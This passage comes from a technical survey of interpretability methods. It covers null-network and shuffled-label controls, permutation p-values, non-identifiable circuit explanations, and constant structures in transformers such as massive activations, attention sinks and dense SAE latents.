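| Shuffled labels | Activations, how often each label occurs | The link between activations and labels | A probe finds more than it could fit by chance |
| Full weight randomization | Architecture, inputs | Everything learned, including embeddings | Training produced the structure |
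| Block-wise weight randomization | Architecture, inputs, trained embeddings | What the randomized blocks learned | The trained blocks add something to the embeddings |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activations | The role of individual units | Individual units are meaningful |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture, initial weights' influence, early learning | Later learning | The structure develops late in training |

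The choice of null input can change the conclusion. If a latent is less active on uniformly random tokens than on text, it may respond to grammar or to common words, which appear no more often than rare ones under uniform sampling. Sampling tokens by their frequency in text can separate these explanations, because it keeps the common words and removes the grammar.

Null inputs should also match the real ones in length. Researchers often compare a short prompt with one that includes several worked examples and attribute the change in activations to the examples' content, but the second prompt is also longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends also comparing with random text of the same length, which takes one extra run per example. Without this comparison, a correlation between the change in activations and the model's performance may be an artifact or have the wrong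 sign.

Even shuffling a prompt's words can change its length in tokens, because the same words may divide into different tokens in a new order. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tried up to 60 shuffles of each math question and kept the one closest in length to the original, which gave an exact match for 799 of 800 questions. For its random-token inputs, it excluded special tokens and those that don't correspond to readable text, which left 94,309 to draw from. It made two versions of these inputs, one with only the question randomized and one with the instruction and the markers around the question randomized too. A trained model may respond strongly to a familiar template, so a random question inside that template can still produce quite normal activity.

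Block-wise randomization is useful when the claim is about what the layers compute. Full randomization also erases the trained embeddings, so it can't show which part of the network is responsible for an effect. The untrained networks in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) have random weights inside the transformer blocks but keep the trained embeddings and the final normalization step.

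Randomly rotating the activations tests claims about individual units, but it doesn't change the accuracy a typical linear probe can reach. Such a probe computes $w \cdot h$ from an activation $h$. If a researcher multiplies every activation by a rotation matrix $Q$, a probe with weights $Qw$ gives the same result, because $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$. Equal accuracy before and after the rotation is therefore guaranteed, so it is not evidence about the network.

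A researcher who uses an early checkpoint as a control needs to know what the network had already learned by then. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that representations of syntax develop before those of meaning. A checkpoint taken after induction heads form but before representations of meaning develop could be a reasonable control for a claim about meaning, but a poor one for a claim about induction heads.

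### Controls that are too easy to pass

Some controls destroy so much structure in the data that almost any finding passes. *PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution there. The paper tested whether the activations encoded particular quantities, such as the diffusion term of the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Every quantity tested easily passed a control that shuffled its values across positions and times. The quantities and the network's activations both vary smoothly, and shuffling the quantities removes their smoothness, as it does with slow brain signals.

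They instead compared each network with null networks, which were either untrained or trained on other equations. A linear probe on the Burgers network recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ (the share of variance it predicts) of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 0.08. The networks trained on other equations are a particularly good control because they show that the result depends on training with this equation, not just on training in general. They then registered five predictions for three new equations, and all five held. In one of them, the probe for a Burgers diffusion term reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, against 0.15 for the null networks.

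Probes on language models can pass an easy control and fail a harder one. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that its probes consistently did better than probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored near chance. But in some models and layers, they did not beat predictions made from the words of the text. In those cases, the probes may be reading information that is available from the text without looking inside the model.

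Shuffled labels are a stricter control when the claim is about an intervention. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) removed a direction associated with a cue from a model's activations and measured the effect. Removing a direction derived from shuffled labels, an edit of similar size, produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the cue, and the claim failed the study's criterion, which required the shuffled-label share to be reliably below 50%.

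A control can also be too easy because it barely changes the task. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether the language model Claude could identify what small networks had learned by reading their weights. One control rearranged the hidden units without changing what the network computed, so a correct reading should have stayed the same. The paper concluded that this control was close to trivial for Claude. Untrained networks were a more informative control, because a confident answer about them would have to come from Claude's prior expectations.

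### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and rest, at a threshold of $p < 0.001$. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

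With that many tests, about eight false positives would be expected even if there were no real activity. Neighboring voxels are also correlated, partly because standard processing smooths the images, so false positives tend to occur in clusters that look like active brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a much more lenient threshold of 0.25. Bennett and colleagues later found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made such a correction.

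In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar result in a language model. They gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

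The salmon's active voxels were noise, and correcting for multiple tests removed them. The random BERT's activations, however, contain real information about the reviews, because different words have different embeddings and random layers don't erase all of those differences. A probe can learn that the vectors for "wonderful" and "awful" go with different labels. Sentiment is therefore decodable from these activations, even though the network has learned nothing about it. Correcting for multiple tests can't prevent researchers from mistaking decodability for learning, so they need to compare the trained network with random ones.

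### Turning null scores into a p-value

Méloux and colleagues propose a standard statistical test for this comparison. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then make $B$ null networks, run the same analysis on each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

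The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the null scores. If so, each of the $B + 1$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the trained network ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The formula gives this value when no null network scores as high as the trained one.

Without the added ones, the researcher would report $p = 0$ in that case, and the test would produce too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that a threshold of $\alpha$ then has a true false-positive rate of

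$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor$ is $B\alpha$ rounded down. With 20 null networks and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or about 9.5%, nearly twice what the researcher intended.

The error matters more when there are many tests. Suppose a researcher tests every latent in a dictionary of 49,152 for a relation with some label, and compares each with 1,000 shuffled versions of the labels. Even if no latent is related to the label, about 49 of them will score higher on the real labels than on all 1,000 shuffles. Reporting $p = 0$ for these would make them significant under any correction for multiple tests. With the right formula, each has a p-value of 1/1001, which is far too large to be significant after a simple correction. A small enough p-value would take nearly a million shuffles. Another method needs far fewer: record the highest score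 that any latent achieves in each shuffle, and compare the best real score with those maxima. This is a single test for the whole dictionary, so 20 shuffles can be enough.

The same principle applies whenever researchers select the best result. If they report the layer where the trained network's probe does best, they must also choose the best layer separately for each null network. They can avoid this selection by fixing the layer in advance, as in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), where no main result depends on choosing a layer after seeing the scores.

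In a random-weight test, each random network counts as one draw. Running the same network on more sentences makes its score more precise but doesn't add draws. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the raw dimensions of three language models and compared each model with one randomly initialized copy. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the trained model scored 0.801 and the random copy 0.608, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is substantial, but the smallest possible p-value with one random network is 1/2, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.

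Percentile rules can also be slightly misleading with so few null networks. Patil and colleagues used 20 for each equation in their original set and required a score above the 95th percentile. Under the usual percentile calculation, a score can pass even if one null network scores higher, which gives $p = 2/21$, or about 0.095.

Méloux and colleagues argue that such tests needn't take much compute, because shuffling labels, rotating activations or re-randomizing a block requires at most one additional run of the network. But the researcher also has to repeat the analysis, which takes little compute for a linear probe. Training 20 additional SAEs on a large model may take more than the original study did.

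### Report the gain as well as the p-value

Suppose a probe scores 0.74 on a trained network. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 20 random-weight networks, which average 0.70, and none of them reaches 0.74. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + 0}{20 + 1} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the gain over the random networks is only 0.04. If guessing would score 0.50, the trained network beats guessing by 0.24 and the random networks beat it by 0.20.

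The p-value depends on the number of null networks as well as on the size of the effect. With 200 random networks, none of which reached 0.74, it would fall to about 0.005, although the gain might still be 0.04. A different probe might score 0.90 when ten random networks average 0.50 and none gets close to 0.90. The gain would be 0.40, but the p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which misses the threshold. If researchers reported only p-values, the gain of 0.04 would look like stronger evidence than the gain of 0.40.

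The gain alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much random networks differ from each other. If their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, a trained network at 0.74 would be unremarkable. The number of test examples also matters. An accuracy of 0.74 on 1,000 independent sentences has a margin of error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the gain. Using the same sentences for every network cancels part of this error. A useful report includes the observed score, the average and spread of the null scores, the number of null networks and the p-value.

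Some statistics need a different baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tests whether explanations of a weather model's predictions depend on its trained weights by measuring how similar they are to explanations from randomized versions of the model. A low similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanations from two randomized models resemble each other, so the paper also makes that comparison among five randomized models. Their explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's.

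### Three probing claims tested against random networks

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three familiar probing claims, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The difference grew in later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that this test was too weak to detect. Individual words reveal a lot about a review's sentiment, which leaves little room for training to improve the score.

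The experiment on parts of speech, such as noun or verb, used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the gains were much smaller than those over always guessing the most common label. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can get much of what it needs from the word's identity, even after random layers have processed it.

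The third claim was that language models develop a map of the world. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. They randomized only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. Before any block, the probe already had an $R^2$ of about 0.45. With random blocks, this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, and trained blocks did slightly better than random ones. The standardized difference between the two was about 25 by the final layers, so the effect was very reliable but modest. Training did put geographic information into this model, but much of it is in the embeddings, and the layers add comparatively little. Full randomization would have combined the contributions of the embeddings and the layers.

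### Passing the test doesn't single out an explanation

Comparison with random networks can show that a finding depends on training, but several incompatible explanations of the trained network may all pass this test. Méloux and colleagues therefore call correcting dead-salmon results a very low bar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a related point about methods that score each input feature's contribution to an output. These scores should change when a researcher randomizes the weights or retrains the model on shuffled labels, but a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative.

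The underlying problem is *non-identifiability*, which means the available evidence doesn't determine a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. Here, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't single one out, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple. A random-weight control doesn't either, because all three circuits reproduce the trained network's output perfectly and would have the same advantage over a random one.

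Additional interventions can distinguish between the circuits in this case. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the $B$-only circuit would output 0, which rules it out. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the $A$-only circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

To make this more general, the paper defines the error of an explanation $e$ as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

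Here $q$ is a question about the network $\mathfrak{C}$ on a chosen set of inputs, such as what it outputs when $A$ is 1. The correct answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation predicts $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference. The distribution $\mu$ determines how much each question counts. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If some candidates predict every answer correctly, adding questions can only reduce their number. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

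An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), found that a very large number of explanations can fit the same small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and listed every possible circuit in it. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also searched the network for places that responded to interventions exactly as one of two candidate algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

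Many of these circuits probably overlap, so the counts may exaggerate how different the explanations are. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Large language models are much larger and also have far more to learn, so it is unclear whether they would have more interpretations or fewer.

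Anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network implements needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Some researchers object that the network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current methods can identify it. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be true, but the claim would still need that evidence. Others expect better methods to solve the problem, though researchers will still need null comparisons to tell whether a new method is better. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, have been statistical remedies, although future improvements may not be.

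Another view is that explanations should be descriptive statistics of what a network computes, without causal claims. This works for a statement such as "these activations correlate with sentiment," and is compatible, according to the paper, with the paper's own approach. It doesn't cover claims that a component carries out a particular step, because those claims are about what would happen if someone changed the component.

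The most practical objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. For example, if a probe reliably detects spam in new messages, its users may not care whether training produced the structure it reads. Méloux and colleagues answer that tests of usefulness can also mislead without a null comparison. The need for that comparison depends on the claim. Accuracy on new messages is enough to show that the probe detects spam. To show that the trained model's activations improve detection, the developer also needs to compare the probe with one trained on a random network, or with a classifier that reads only the text.

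The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses. A researcher can reasonably look through hundreds of latents without computing a p-value for each. But before claiming that one of them reflects something the network learned, they should test it on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

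## Measure what stays constant across inputs, and test what it does

Some of a network's activity is the same for every input, which is the "constant" sense of intrinsic. Researchers usually measure this constant part by averaging activations over many inputs. The average doesn't show what the network uses it for, and a small constant may affect the predictions more than a large one. Researchers therefore also change the constant part and check whether the predictions get worse.

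### Splitting an activation into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, run $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each through a transformer and record the residual stream vector $h_{c,t}$ at position $t$ of text $c$. At each layer, they split this vector into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

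$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every text and position. The position part depends only on the position, and the context part depends only on the text, so the context part can capture a text's topic. The remainder, $\text{resid}_{c,t}$, includes most of the effect of individual tokens.

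For a single unit with two contexts and two positions, the calculation fits in a small table:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Context 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

The global mean is 6.5. The position parts are −1.5 and +1.5, and the context parts are −0.5 and +0.5. For the second position of the second context, these add up to 6.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8.5, so the remainder is 0.5. The other remainders are 0.5 or −0.5.

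The squared activations add up to 25 + 49 + 25 + 81 = 180. The mean accounts for 169 of this, position for 9, context for 1 and the remainder for 1. The squares always add up this way because the position parts sum to zero over positions and the context parts sum to zero over contexts. Position accounts for 9/11 (82%) of the variance once the mean is removed, but only 5% of the total with the mean included, so a researcher reporting a share has to specify which total it refers to.

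Small samples inflate these shares. If the four numbers were independent random draws, position, context and the remainder would each get a third of the variance on average. In larger samples of random numbers, with $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, position gets about $1/C$ of the variance and context about $1/T$. With thousands of texts, the share that position gets by chance is negligible, but if the texts are only 20 tokens long, context still gets about 5% by chance.

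The position part can also contain content. If every text in the sample starts with a headline, the average at the first few positions will partly reflect headlines. Starting each text at a random point in its document reduces this problem.

### What the parts look like in trained models

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position parts occupied only about 9 to 13 dimensions, although these models' vectors have hundreds or thousands. Neighboring positions had similar vectors, which often traced a spiral. The context parts formed clusters by document or topic. In GPT-2, on a corpus of web pages, the average cosine similarity between context parts was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 across clusters.

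The position part was much smaller in Llama 2, the newest of these models. One measure compares the strongest direction among the position parts with the strongest direction among all activations after removing the mean. It was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web pages, but 0.14 for Llama 2. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, so its position part has to arise inside the network.

The position and context parts were also nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with a similarity of 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. In Llama 2 the similarity ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the corpus, so the two parts are less clearly separated.

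The smooth spiral depends on what the network learned. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, its position parts changed abruptly from one position to the next. The ten lowest frequencies explained about 50% of the pattern of similarities between these parts, compared with over 99% in GPT-2.

The decomposition can also help explain attention, because a head's score for a pair of tokens splits into products of the two tokens' parts. In GPT-2, heads that attend to neighboring tokens relied mostly on the position parts. Induction heads relied on the context part and remainder, as expected if they match repeated tokens.

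### Position vectors and bias-like terms

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, tested what the constant parts do. Their position vector is the global mean plus the position part. They continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings, and then removed parts of the first four tokens' vectors from the attention computation.

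The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the version without position encoding, removing the position vectors from the first four tokens raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000, while removing everything else from those tokens raised it only to 8.20. Later tokens therefore depend much more on the constant part of the first four tokens than on their content.

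The version with rotary encoding was less sensitive. Removing the position vectors raised its perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28. Removing only the position part and leaving the global mean in place raised it to over 1,000, so the damage depends on what remains in the vector as well as what the researcher removes.

Dong and colleagues also used position vectors to study long texts. In the version without position encoding, the vectors changed sharply beyond the training length, and attention to the first tokens lost its usual pattern. Replacing the vectors in critical layers with interpolated ones let the model handle longer texts without further training.

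Another approach separates the contributions of individual tokens. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, write the scores for the next token as

$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} z'_{i,k} + b_i$$

Here $z'_{i,k}$ is the contribution of token $k$, and the "bias-like" term $b_i$ collects the effects of all the biases in the network. The method estimates a token's importance by subtracting its contribution and measuring how much the probability of the next word changes.

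The sum is exact, but $b_i$ varies with the input. For each input, the method passes the biases through that input's attention weights, rescales them by the spread of its activations, and replaces each non-linear unit by its tangent line at that input. For the unit with output $\max(0, x+1)$ from the earlier example, the bias-like term is 0 when $x = -3$ and 1 when $x = -0.5$. In the second case, however, removing the bias would lower the output by only 0.5. Finding the constant part of $b_i$ still requires averaging it over inputs.

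### Massive activations

The most extreme constants in language models are a few very large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations that a short sentence produced at a given layer were massive. They were always in the same two entries of the activation vector, and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

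Their values hardly changed between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while an activation near the median averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made Llama 2 7B's perplexity infinite and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The model's performance therefore depends on these values but not on their variation, so they work like biases. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of activations near the median, which did no harm, but this is weak evidence because those activations were already close to zero.

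Newer models vary much more. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, with a start token before each text. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
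| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | none found | none found |

Replacing massive activations with their averages was harmless in every tested model that had them, but zeroing them severely damaged some models and barely affected others. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail. In Falcon 2 11B, the activations grow in several steps over the middle layers, so later layers may restore some of what zeroing at one layer removes. If so, this test understates the activations' importance.

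Researchers disagree about how these activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to an early feed-forward block that acts as an amplifier. Its output in the affected entries is roughly $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the block's input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Only tokens whose vectors point along $s$ get massive activations. One or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models. It finds that a single entry of the block's input triggers massive activations once it passes a threshold.

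If massive activations serve as biases, a network with explicit biases in its attention heads shouldn't need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and value to each attention head of GPT-2, and after training the model had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this change doesn't eliminate massive activations in every model.

### One token can dominate the averages

Massive activations can distort any measurement based on squared activations, including the four-part decomposition. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, with average values of about −1,278 and −788, whose squares add up to about 2.25 million. If all 5,120 entries at every other token had a magnitude of 1, which is higher than typical, the squares for each of those tokens would add up to 5,120, and the first token would count as much as 440 of them.

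In texts of 128 tokens, position would account for about 77% of the variance even if the other 127 positions were indistinguishable on average. A researcher could easily conclude from this figure that the whole network is organized by position. Computing the shares with and without the first token shows whether that token is responsible.

The same problem affects measures of how diverse a layer's representations are. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations make these representations look more compressed. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, compression in the middle layers appeared together with extreme activations at the start token. The compression therefore comes partly from one token, and needn't mean that the other tokens' representations have become more alike.

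### Why heads attend to the first token

Attention sinks usually occur at the start of a text. Researchers often measure them by counting the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a strict threshold of 0.8 for Llama 3.1. They found that 46% of heads exceeded it in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

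One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. If the sink's value vector (what the head would copy) is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined such a head in Gemma 7B. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector. The head would look constant on text without apostrophes, just as an induction head would on text without repetition.

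*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this idea for a simple task. A network must output the average of the earlier tokens when it meets a trigger, and zero at every other position. A single layer of standard attention can do this with vanishing error only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start token whenever there is no trigger. Networks whose attention weights needn't sum to one learned the same task without a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) extends the result to a broader class of tasks, under mild assumptions about the geometry of the representations.

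Training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues support the same explanation. They gave attention heads a gate that could reduce the heads' output. When the gate depended on the current activation, attention sinks disappeared with little effect on perplexity. When it was fixed, or depended only on the position or the token's original embedding, the sinks remained. Sinks therefore seem to serve an input-driven purpose, even though the attention goes to the same place across inputs.

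Barbero and colleagues propose a broader reason doing nothing is useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep network too much mixing would make their representations indistinguishable. Sinks slow the mixing. In support, small models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none. In Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt also affected the other tokens more when the prompt had no start token.

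That last test is hard to interpret because the additional mixing in Gemma may have occurred only because the network was malfunctioning. In their own small models, removing a start token that had always been present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Some sinks do contribute something. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from *broadcast* sinks, which send the same substantial vector to many positions. Both produce the same stripe in a plot of attention weights, so the researchers look at the value vectors instead. If a position receives at least $1 - \epsilon$ of a head's attention and the head's output is no larger than $\delta$, then the value vector $v_s$ at the sink must satisfy

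$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.1 and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.16. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the updates it sends to different positions point in nearly the same direction.

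Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, with do-nothing sinks mostly in early and middle layers and broadcast sinks mostly in deeper ones. Setting a sink's value vector to zero had little effect for do-nothing sinks but a clear effect for broadcast sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's. This suggests that sinks share some content, though a broadcast sink may also collect information about the particular image.

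Massive activations are one way to make a sink, and the two usually occur at the same tokens, but a network can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which 46% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 3,818. Changing how the network normalizes its activations reduced the largest activation to 92, but 42% of heads still had sinks and perplexity was almost the same.

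Not all sinks fit the account based on the first token and standard attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks in some language models that differ fundamentally from those at the start token. Their cause is unknown. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mamba, which processes text recurrently and has no attention heads. The researchers rewrote Mamba's computation in a form that resembles attention and found that the first token's share grew with depth. They had to adapt the sink measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those for transformers. But the result suggests that sink-like patterns can arise even without weights that must sum to one.

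### Replacing attention with its average

If many attention patterns are nearly constant, a network might work with patterns that don't depend on the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that average for every input. They then trained a classifier on the frozen model's activations for each of six English tasks.

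Replacing all the heads lowered performance by an average of 8%, but replacing only the half that depended least on the input made almost no difference. Better models lost more performance, which suggests that they make more use of input-driven attention.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version with all attention weights set to zero.

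| Task | Original | Average attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Find names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Find parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The review and part-of-speech tasks need little attention of any kind, so they are weak tests of whether attention has to vary with the input. Finding names needs information from other tokens, but a fixed attention pattern supplies most of it. Judging grammar depends much more on attention that responds to the sentence. The models also lost more performance on predicting missing words, the task they were trained for.

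The setup also favored constant attention. Hassid and colleagues always placed a special separator token at the same position, and about 40% of the averaged heads put most of their weight on this token or the one at the start. If the separator had moved with the length of the text, the average would have spread the weight on it over many positions.

These results are from 2022 and don't carry over directly to current language models. A head can attend to the first token nearly all the time and still matter when it attends elsewhere, so Llama 3.1's many sinks don't show that constant attention would work even better there. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the start token in 90% of cases and on an apostrophe in the other 10%. Averaging gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a pattern the head never produces. With those fixed weights, the head would contribute a little in the 90% of cases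 where it should do nothing, and far too little in the rest.

### Latents that are active on most tokens

SAE latents should be active on only a few tokens, but many are active on 10% to 50% of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training by removing the directions of all dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared again in the new SAE.

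The researchers conclude that density is an "intrinsic property" of the residual stream, meaning that it comes from the activations, not the SAE. But the latents still vary from token to token. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others respond to parts of speech, or raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens.

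Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. On almost every token, one of the two might be active, but which one depends on the input.

Some pairs in the middle layers seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other and had a language model judge which theme the continuation matched. For this pair, 4% of judgments were unclear when the examples of each theme came from the same text, compared with 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on one corpus could therefore be wrong for almost any new text.

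Activation frequency is a poor measure of how constant a latent is. A latent that is active on every token, with strengths between 1 and 10, may carry a lot of information about the input. A constant direction may also not appear as a latent, because the SAE's bias can represent it. Researchers should measure how much a latent's strength varies, and test the latent by fixing its strength at the average.

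### Constants that researchers add

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, describe "spontaneous neurons" in language models, a term inspired by the brain's spontaneous activity. These are vectors that the researchers added, not activity they found in the models. Their aim was to repair models that run faster because software sets small activations to zero. If $S(X)$ is the activation after this step and $W$ is the next weight matrix, they compute

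$$Y = W S(X) + W\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the same for every input. They train only these vectors, so that the model's predictions match those of the original as closely as possible. After training, $W\alpha$ can become part of an ordinary bias.

The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text with half of the activations set to zero.

| Model | Original | Half set to zero | With added vectors |
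|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 12.14 | 17.03 | 15.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 |

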